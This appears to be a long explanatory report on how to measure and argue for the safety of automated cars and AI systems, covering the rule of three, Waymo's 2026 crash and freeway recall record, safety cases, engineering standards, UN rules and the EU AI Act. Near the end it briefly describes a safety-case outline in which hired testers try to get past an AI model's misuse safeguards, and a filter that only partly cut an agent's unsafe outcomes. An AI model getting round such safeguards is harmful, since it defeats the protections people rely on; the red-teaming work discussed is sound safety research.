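*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Twenty clean runs give a bound of about 15% (the exact figure is 14%), 300 give 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%. The bound is the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, and the actual rate may be far lower or even zero. One failure in *n* runs raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

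The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that the system stays the same throughout and that somebody notices every failure. All four assumptions are hard to satisfy for a learned system in a changing environment.

### A billion hours, or 275 million miles

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft software in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software". The usual target is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about 342,000 years, or a thousand computers running in parallel about 342 years.

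Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams each write a version of the program and the aircraft follows the majority. As with an AI and its monitor, the extra versions help much less if their failures share a cause, and programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Showing that the failures are independent would take about as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

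Driving has a less demanding target, because human drivers crash far more often than airliners do. In "Driving to Safety" (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

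They concluded that developers cannot show that a car is safe by test driving alone before selling it. This still holds for a new model, but a company that deploys its cars anyway can accumulate the miles afterwards, as Waymo has done.

### Counting what engineers already know

The rule of three ignores the evidence engineers usually have from design reviews, simulations and track tests. Conservative Bayesian inference gives this evidence some weight without claiming more than it supports. Bayesian inference normally requires a prior, which states how likely every possible failure rate is before testing starts. Few engineers could honestly supply one. In the conservative version, they need to make only one judgement, such as how confident they are that the system meets its design goal.

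Let *g* be the goal, *r* the highest tolerable failure rate and *θ* the engineers' confidence, before any driving, that the true rate is *g* or lower. Many priors fit that single statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. It places all the confidence *θ* exactly at *g*, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It places the rest of the probability just above *r*, where the system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is tolerable is then at least:

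*θ*e^(−*gn*) / [*θ*e^(−*gn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*rn*)]

For example, let *r* be Kalra and Paddock's benchmark and *g* be a tenth of it. The table shows how many miles without a death would raise the confidence to 95%.

| Confidence in the goal before driving | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 60% | 259 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence can therefore replace most of the driving, but moderate evidence can replace almost none of it. At 50%, the requirement is even higher than the 275 million given by the rule of three. The two figures have slightly different meanings, because the first concerns a degree of belief and the second concerns how often a method would mislead.

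The 90% is hard to justify. Using it means claiming that the car is probably ten times safer than human drivers, and Kalra and Paddock showed that such a claim is hard to support by driving. The evidence for it has to come from elsewhere, such as simulations of known validity, and engineers who overestimate the figure will stop testing too early. Like the rule, the formula also assumes that failures are independent and that the system does not change.

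### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on any driverless system comes from Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 180 crashes, compared with the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent than for human drivers.

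The total is close to the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it does not show that deaths are as rare as with human drivers. The rule of three applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

To build a fair human benchmark, Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and each vehicle's miles count toward the total. Federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for this. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most,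 which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

The adjustment for unreported crashes is the easiest step to question, but without it the benchmark would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo applies no such adjustment to airbag deployments and finds the same 82% reduction. Its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, so this comparison also helps to answer the objection that robotaxis often travel empty and so have fewer people to injure.

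The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it shows the effect of replacing the average driver, not a careful one. It is not adjusted for the time of day. Human drivers have older cars on average, but a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that this explains little of the difference in claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

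The reduction was also smaller for rear-end crashes, which fell by 48% and account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. Waymo's summary does not separate the cases in which its car was in front, so it cannot show how often unexpected braking contributed.

### What outsiders have found

An independent analysis reached a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers had to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

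The results varied between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses count different crashes over different years, so they do not contradict each other, but the result clearly depends on which crashes are counted.

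The institute could not collect its own data, so it analysed the crash reports that companies send to the government and the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

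All these rates include crashes that other people caused. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 major crashes and attributed most of them to human error. The clearest case against Waymo was a wheel that came off in Austin, which was a mechanical failure rather than a software error. The review supports Waymo's record, though one writer's judgement of fault is weaker evidence than a count of injuries.

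The most serious objection is that the system keeps changing. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's cars and software may now differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly, and that each software version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but the second means that the record cannot show whether the latest version is safe.

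New software can introduce a fault. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. It covers only software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. The fix does not seem to have ended the problem. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations it is examining came after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

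### The freeway record of 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. Within six months, its cars were driving into closed lanes where people were working.

The first half of this timeline comes from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The second half draws on *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

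| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passes ramp-closure signs and enters planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | The same thing happens five more times in Phoenix, and Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
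| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway operations begin to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents occur in closed lanes |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more incidents occur in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

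According to the recall filing, the cars either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software was meant to correct both errors and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. The cars may have returned to freeways before passengers did, since Sataua says freeway rides resumed in late July.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents happened after restrictions and corrective measures had been introduced in response to incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California. The company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries.

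On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo still had no fix. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

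### Why both records can be true

Waymo's crash statistics and California's order concern different roads and different events, so they don't contradict each other. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them. The 82% reduction on city streets is therefore almost no evidence about how its cars handle a closed freeway lane.

The crash statistics also reflect a hazard like the one that prompted the order only after it has injured somebody, such as a road worker. None of the closed-lane incidents, of which there were at least 24, injured anybody, so they would not have added to the number of injury crashes even if the comparison had included freeways. If one in 50 such incidents injures somebody, 24 would be expected to produce about half an injury crash, too few to notice in a record of 180.

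Even a count of incidents per mile would not say much about how well the cars handle closures, because most miles contain none. What matters is the number of encounters. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles, and a fleet drives 10 million miles without entering one. Per mile, the rule of three gives an impressive bound of 3 failures in 10 million. But the fleet has met only 1,000 closures, so the bound on its failure rate per closure is:

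3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

The two bounds describe the same record, but the difference between them matters when the fleet grows or its routes change. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would meet 500 closures, and at a failure rate of 0.3% it would enter a closed lane about three times every two weeks. If it also began to drive at night, when closures might be ten times as common, it would do so about twice a day with the same software.

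The same arithmetic applies to a software fix. If a car used to enter one in every 100 closed lanes it encountered, it must pass 300 without entering any to show that the new software is any better, which takes 3 million miles in this example. Showing that the software is ten times better takes 30 million miles. Engineers can stage closures on a track or in simulation to collect these encounters sooner, and they would have to do so for cars to return to freeways within days of a software update, as Waymo's began to do in June.

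The recall filing gives the number of closures that cars entered but not the number they handled correctly, so an outsider cannot tell whether the cars failed in 1 in 20 encounters or 1 in 20,000. This may not have mattered much for California's decision, because the incidents continued after the company had twice changed how it operated and once replaced the software. But a regulator deciding when to let the cars back would need to know the failure rate.

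### Failures that arrive together

The 0.3% bound is too optimistic if the encounters are not independent, and Waymo's incidents came in groups. Five happened on one day in Phoenix, seven cars failed on one day in the Bay Area, and three cars entered the same closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Such groups are to be expected when every car runs the same software, because an unusual arrangement of cones that causes one car to fail will probably cause the next one to fail too.

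Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent trials a set of related ones is worth. If *m* cars meet each closure and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, the effective number is:

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose the 1,000 encounters consist of 10 cars at each of 100 closures. If the cars at each closure always succeed or fail together, *ρ* is 1 and the encounters count as only 100 independent trials, so the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound is about 1.65%.

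Correlated failures can also concentrate the damage in a single event, as when the San Francisco blackout stopped Waymo's cars across the city. A fleet's average failure rate does not include such events until one has happened.

A software update is another shared cause, since it can change every car in a fleet within days. Read strictly, the rule of three sets *n* back to zero after each update. That is too strict for a small change to a map but about right for a new perception system. Most updates fall between these, and engineers can use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over some confidence from the old version. To do this, they need a reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe, and the school-bus recall shows that a new version can be less safe.

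### An assistant with millions of users

An AI assistant can have far more encounters in a day than a car fleet has in a year. Suppose an assistant has 5 million users who each start two conversations a day, or 10 million conversations in total, and its developer has tested it on 10,000 typical conversations without finding a dangerous answer. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of dangerous answers, which allows up to 3,000 a day. To show that there is no more than one a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a dangerous answer.

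Typical conversations are also a poor test for rare dangers. If one in 10,000 concerns a medical emergency, the developer's test set contains about one emergency. Testing 3,000 emergencies directly would be much more useful. If the assistant handled them all safely, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.1% per emergency, or about one dangerous answer a day, since its users bring it about 1,000 emergencies a day. This bound would hold only if the test cases were independent and resembled what frightened people type.

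It might seem easier to release the assistant and count its failures, because 10 million conversations accumulate in a day. This works only if somebody notices the failures. A car crash leaves damage and usually a report, whereas a man who stays at home with chest pain because an assistant told him to rest may never connect the two, and neither may his doctor. If *d* is the share of failures that come to light, the bound after *n* conversations with no known failure is:

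*p* ≈ 3/(*n* × *d*)

If the developer learns of one in every 1,000 dangerous answers (*d* = 0.001), then 10 million conversations without a complaint provide only as much evidence as 10,000 tests, and the bound is back at 0.03%. Having experts review a random sample of real emergency conversations would increase *d* considerably but also raise questions about privacy.

All users also share one model, so a single undiscovered error can affect everyone who describes a stroke in a certain way. Developers can fix the model for everyone at once, an advantage over retraining doctors, but they have to find the error first. Each new version needs its own evidence, which is hard to gather when a developer replaces its models every few months.

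## Safety cases, standards and law

When a developer replaces its model every few months, someone has to decide whether to release each new one without a long record of its performance. That decision is usually based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the new international rules on automated driving rely on them.

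A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops safely if its camera fails". Evidence might be a test result or a field record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is the easiest part to leave unstated.

### A safety case for stale data

Suppose a hospital wants to show that the insulin assistant fails safely when its patient data are stale. It must first define "stale" and "fails safely". In this invented example, a glucose reading is stale after ten minutes, a medication list after an hour and a body weight after a week. Failing safely means that the assistant stops the insulin at once and a nurse takes over within 30 minutes. The safety case covers adults with type 1 diabetes on one ward.

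| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant detects stale data before every dose | 300 tests with old timestamps, all detected | A timestamp that shows when a file was copied, not when someone measured the patient |
| It then stops the insulin and calls a nurse | The same 300 tests, run with a real pump | A network failure that blocks the call |
| A nurse takes over within 30 minutes | Response times for 500 alarms | An outage in which 40 assistants call the same two nurses |
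| The patient can safely go without insulin for that long | Clinical studies and a review by two specialists | A patient who is already developing ketoacidosis |

The argument is that stale data cannot lead to a harmful dose if all four claims are true. One false claim is enough to break it, so doubts about the claims add up. If *d*ᵢ is the reviewers' doubt about claim *i*, then:

confidence that every claim is true ≥ 1 − Σ *d*ᵢ

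With a 5% doubt about each of the four claims, confidence in the whole case could be as low as 80%. The formula holds even if the doubts aren't independent.

The 300 clean tests support the first claim only for data with old timestamps. For such data, they put the failure rate below about 1% by the rule of three. The assistant could still miss old data that carries a new timestamp. For example, if the records system fails and a backup server stamps each file with the time it copied it, yesterday's medication list could appear to be two minutes old, and the assistant would use it to calculate a dose.

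A reason to doubt part of a safety case is called a defeater. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein distinguish defeaters by what they attack. The copied timestamps are an undercutting defeater, because they mean the claim no longer follows from the evidence. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as would a report that the assistant once used an old body weight. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as a discovery that the clock on the test computer was wrong.

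The hospital could repair the first claim by requiring every record to include the time of measurement and having the assistant treat any record without one as stale. But if many older records lack one, the assistant will call the nurses far more often, and the response times in the third row will no longer apply. Repairing one claim can invalidate another, so the hospital has to review the whole case after each change.

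### Looking for support instead of flaws

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. Nancy Leveson made this argument in "The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation" (2011). The best-known example involves a British military aircraft.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. But the people who prepared the case assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

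One remedy is to require authors to list the defeaters and answer each one. This makes them argue against their own case and leaves a record of the doubts they could not resolve. It works less well if the people who missed a hazard also write the list. A long list of answered defeaters can make a case look thorough even if the important one is missing, so somebody outside the team should contribute to it.

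Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road-safety regulator NHTSA that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, accepts that an independent perspective can help but wants manufacturers to be able to use their own staff as reviewers, if those staff are organisationally separate from the development team. It also points out that the draft UN rules did not specify what qualifications reviewers need or who is responsible if they approve an unsafe system.

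Staff reviewers may understand the system better than outsiders, but their employer can put pressure on them. Outside reviewers can also fail. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the company that acted as independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, for not doing its job properly. What reviewers are free to examine and report probably matters as much as who pays them.

Monitoring after release can reveal defeaters that the authors and reviewers did not think of. For example, the hospital could keep recording nurses' response times and reopen the case if more than a few responses take longer than 30 minutes. Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes are the kind of evidence that should reopen a case, even though nobody was hurt.

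For cars, engineers also want warning signs that appear before a crash. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two such measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Separating the two is useful but easier than predicting which software version will crash more often. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the miles driven and whether the car was outside its operational design domain, attempted a fallback or used remote assistance. Outsiders could use such reports to check particular claims, which they can't do with only a count of crashes.

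A company also has to decide whether its safety case justifies releasing the system. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes Waymo's approach, which includes a separate assessment of whether the case is credible. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro et al., 2026) proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether to release an automated driving system. Most concern crashes and system safety, but one is impeded progress, which would cover a fleet that blocks streets without hitting anyone.

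### What the standards cover

An automated car might hit a pedestrian because a wire has broken, because its camera cannot see through fog, or because its training images included too few people in wheelchairs. Different standards deal with these causes.

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers faults such as a broken wire. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how easily someone could avoid it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. A loss of braking at speed would usually be level D, for which the standard's target is fewer than 10 dangerous hardware failures per billion hours. The controllability rating normally assumes a driver who can react, but an empty robotaxi has no driver. The standard also does little to address hazards that arise when every part works as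 designed, as in the Cruise crash.

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a camera's limits in fog. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car drives, then search for unknown ones. The standard does not settle how much searching is enough. Finding no new hazards may only mean that the search was too small. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 is sufficient for cars at Level 3 and above.

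ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas in those two standards to AI components in vehicles. It covers choosing training data, developing and testing the model, and monitoring it after release, so it is the natural place to deal with the missing wheelchair users. It doesn't set an acceptable number of missed detections, because that depends on what the rest of the car can compensate for. As a publicly available specification (PAS), it required less agreement than a full international standard.

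AMLAS, a free method from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, is more detailed and covers a single learned component. Its six stages address the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. For the pedestrian detector, engineers would first turn the car's safety requirement into one for the model, such as a maximum number of consecutive images in which it may miss a wheelchair user within 40 metres. They would then have to show that the data contain enough wheelchair users to train and test it. AMLAS works only if someone can state that requirement, and it does not show that the whole car is safe.

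UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle, together with the infrastructure and company processes it relies on. Its long lists of hazards and common mistakes partly counter confirmation bias, because a company must address each relevant item or explain why it does not apply. UL 4600 sets no threshold for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow it carefully and accept different levels of risk. A separate document, ISO 5083, gives more guidance on design and testing.

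### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its AI guidance in stages, starting with the uses that leave people most involved. It classifies AI that assists a person as Level 1, AI that works in a team with a person as Level 2, and more autonomous AI as Level 3. Its March 2024 concept paper covers only the first two levels.

One of the paper's objectives is that a system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is assured, and indicate when they do not. This makes a detector for unexpected inputs part of the expected design, although the theoretical limits on detection still apply.

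In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, with consultation running into February 2026. The proposal, which is not yet binding, turns the earlier guidance into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular parts of aviation. This first set of specifications does not cover the harder case of an aircraft that relies on learned components with nobody able to take over.

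### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted its rules on fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. One version, Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. According to the United Nations, it counts as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country then decides whether to incorporate all or part of it into national law.

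The two versions have the same main elements:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence
- monitoring and reporting after release, supported by a data recorder in each vehicle

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. This is reasonable because a company could train its cars to pass any fixed test, but it makes approval depend heavily on how well an authority can judge a long technical argument. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that any country has the technical capacity to review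 safety cases at the depth envisaged in the January draft. The Alliance is an industry group with an interest in lighter review, but its concern is plausible.

#### The competent and careful driver

As quoted in the UK Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026), Regulation No. 185 requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The department considers this stricter than matching the average driver. Waymo's crash rate is low compared with that of average drivers, so it is weaker evidence of meeting the stricter standard.

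Britain's law commissions considered two alternatives to the competent and careful standard: a driver who never causes an accident, and driving that is safer overall than the human average. Respondents to their consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. The department now proposes to adopt that standard, partly because a stricter one could delay vehicles that would make roads safer.

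The carmakers' alliance and Consumer Reports agree that the UN benchmark needs objective criteria, but disagree about what regulators should do until those exist. The alliance wants to rely on the broader principle that a vehicle should pose no unreasonable risk, while Consumer Reports wants enforceable standards and independent checks. The broader principle is no easier to measure than the benchmark, so replacing the benchmark with it would still leave regulators without objective criteria.

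According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft UN guidance lets manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark and does not favour any one approach. One approach compares the vehicle with a model of a driver, and another starts from a list of competent behaviours. Either could give useful evidence, but results from two companies may be impossible to compare.

Any benchmark that reduces safety to one number also omits information, such as who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a standard for deciding how safe is safe enough. Most people would not consider a fleet careful if it halved total injuries but hit more road workers.

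#### What the rules say about fallbacks

The January draft required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move, which would have prohibited the Cruise car from pulling over. The carmakers' alliance objects that in much of the United States there may be no such agent nearby. The rule needs some exceptions, but a slow emergency response is a weak reason to let a car move when someone may be underneath it.

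The requirement to test fallbacks is looser. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, leaves manufacturers to justify how many fallback tests are "sufficient" and removes a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. Different vehicles need different tests, but 20 tests show very little about rare failures, even if the manufacturer justifies that number well. An authority would have to reject the justification to get more evidence.

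According to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators also proposed in June that companies document what each simulation tool covers and where it is unreliable. This would make it easier to find undermining defeaters (reasons to doubt the evidence) in a safety case that relies mostly on simulation.

Work on the gaps began before the regulation took effect. GlobalAutoRegs lists several papers for an October 2026 meeting, including a British one that identifies requirements with no matching assessment and vice versa. Another covers what a vehicle must do after it has reached a mitigated risk condition. Japan raised concerns about cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to steering. Such a model can respond flexibly, but engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause, and developers cannot build the safety case component by component.

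In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters cover safety cases, work zones and behaviour after a crash. The guidance may improve practice, but companies do not have to follow it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, these systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. One way to achieve this is through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans".

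*Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems* (ai-act-law.eu) explains the purpose of the requirement and gives the example of "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation (fail-safe plans)" when the system detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. This nearly equates fail-safe behaviour with stopping, although "safely" would rule out simply switching off a ventilator. Article 15 is broader because it also covers backups, which can keep the function going. Unlike a recital, it is legally binding in itself.

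Under Article 14, on human oversight, a stop button should similarly let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". An agent that stopped partway through moving a clinic's calendar would not have halted in a safe state.

None of these provisions sets a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and delays in writing them helped to push back the deadlines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments published in July, gives these dates:

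| Kind of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency medical triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An Annex III system already on the market before its deadline has to comply only if the provider substantially modifies it afterwards. Whether a constantly changing product has to comply will therefore depend largely on what counts as a substantial modification. Systems that public authorities use have a separate 2030 deadline.

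The insulin assistant would probably fall in the second row as a medical device. Classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider intends, so a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about chest pain, even though its advice may be as dangerous as a medical device's.

Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars or aircraft. Section B of Annex I lists the laws on motor vehicles, and on civil aviation as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products covered by that section. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under those laws. The July amendments moved machinery to section B, so many industrial robots will also depend mainly on rules for their own sector.

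Applying the AI Act's requirements through sector rules avoids giving carmakers two overlapping sets of requirements, and the vehicle rules are more specific in some respects. The European Union already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to show that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks. But the level of protection depends on how quickly and how well the Act's requirements are incorporated into each sector's rules.

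### Guardrails on general-purpose models

Standards such as AMLAS start from a component with a defined job, but a general-purpose model has no defined job until somebody deploys it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) point out in *What's Your Context* that these models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context. They build on *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the same York centre as AMLAS, which calls for a safety case that covers the whole system and its use, including ethical effects such as unequal treatment.

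Developers often add guardrails, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced the paper *AI Guardrails*, suggests that the idea of guardrails may be too simple and that safety engineering offers more specific ways to control risk.

That doubt seems justified. Engineers can calculate which vehicles a guardrail on a mountain road will stop because they know its position and strength, but a learned filter has no clear boundary between what it blocks and what it lets through. "The model has guardrails" is also too vague to be useful in a safety case, because it doesn't specify which hazard the filter controls, how often it fails or whether it fails on the same inputs as the model. The security filter tested with AgentCanary nearly halved GLM-5's unsafe outcomes, which supports a claim that the filter helps but contradicts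 a claim that it keeps the agent safe.

The objection is much weaker for controls that do not rely on a model's judgement. A hospital can build and verify a switch that blocks every dose when the glucose reading is more than ten minutes old. It can also deny the model permission to delete patient records. These controls cover only hazards that someone can state in advance, but an engineer can make a precise claim about each control.

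Researchers have published outlines of safety cases for general-purpose models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model is safe in one respect because it is not capable enough to help much with cyberattacks. That argument fails once models become capable enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires people to get past its safeguards, measures how much effort they need, and estimates how many real attackers that effort would deter. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release.

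This is more rigorous than listing the filters, but the estimate depends on the hired attackers being as skilled and persistent as real ones. Both outlines also concern people who want to cause harm, so they would not cover a technician who carelessly asks an assistant to "clear the old exports". A case for that hazard would need evidence about ambiguous requests, permissions and backups where the assistant works.

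Dividing the case this way also helps when the model is updated often. If the hospital replaces the model behind the insulin assistant, its evidence about the independent switch, the pump and the nurses' response times can remain valid, provided the new model does not call the nurses more often. The evidence about how well the old model detected contradictions in a patient's record does not carry over, so the hospital has to repeat those tests on the new model before it doses any patients.
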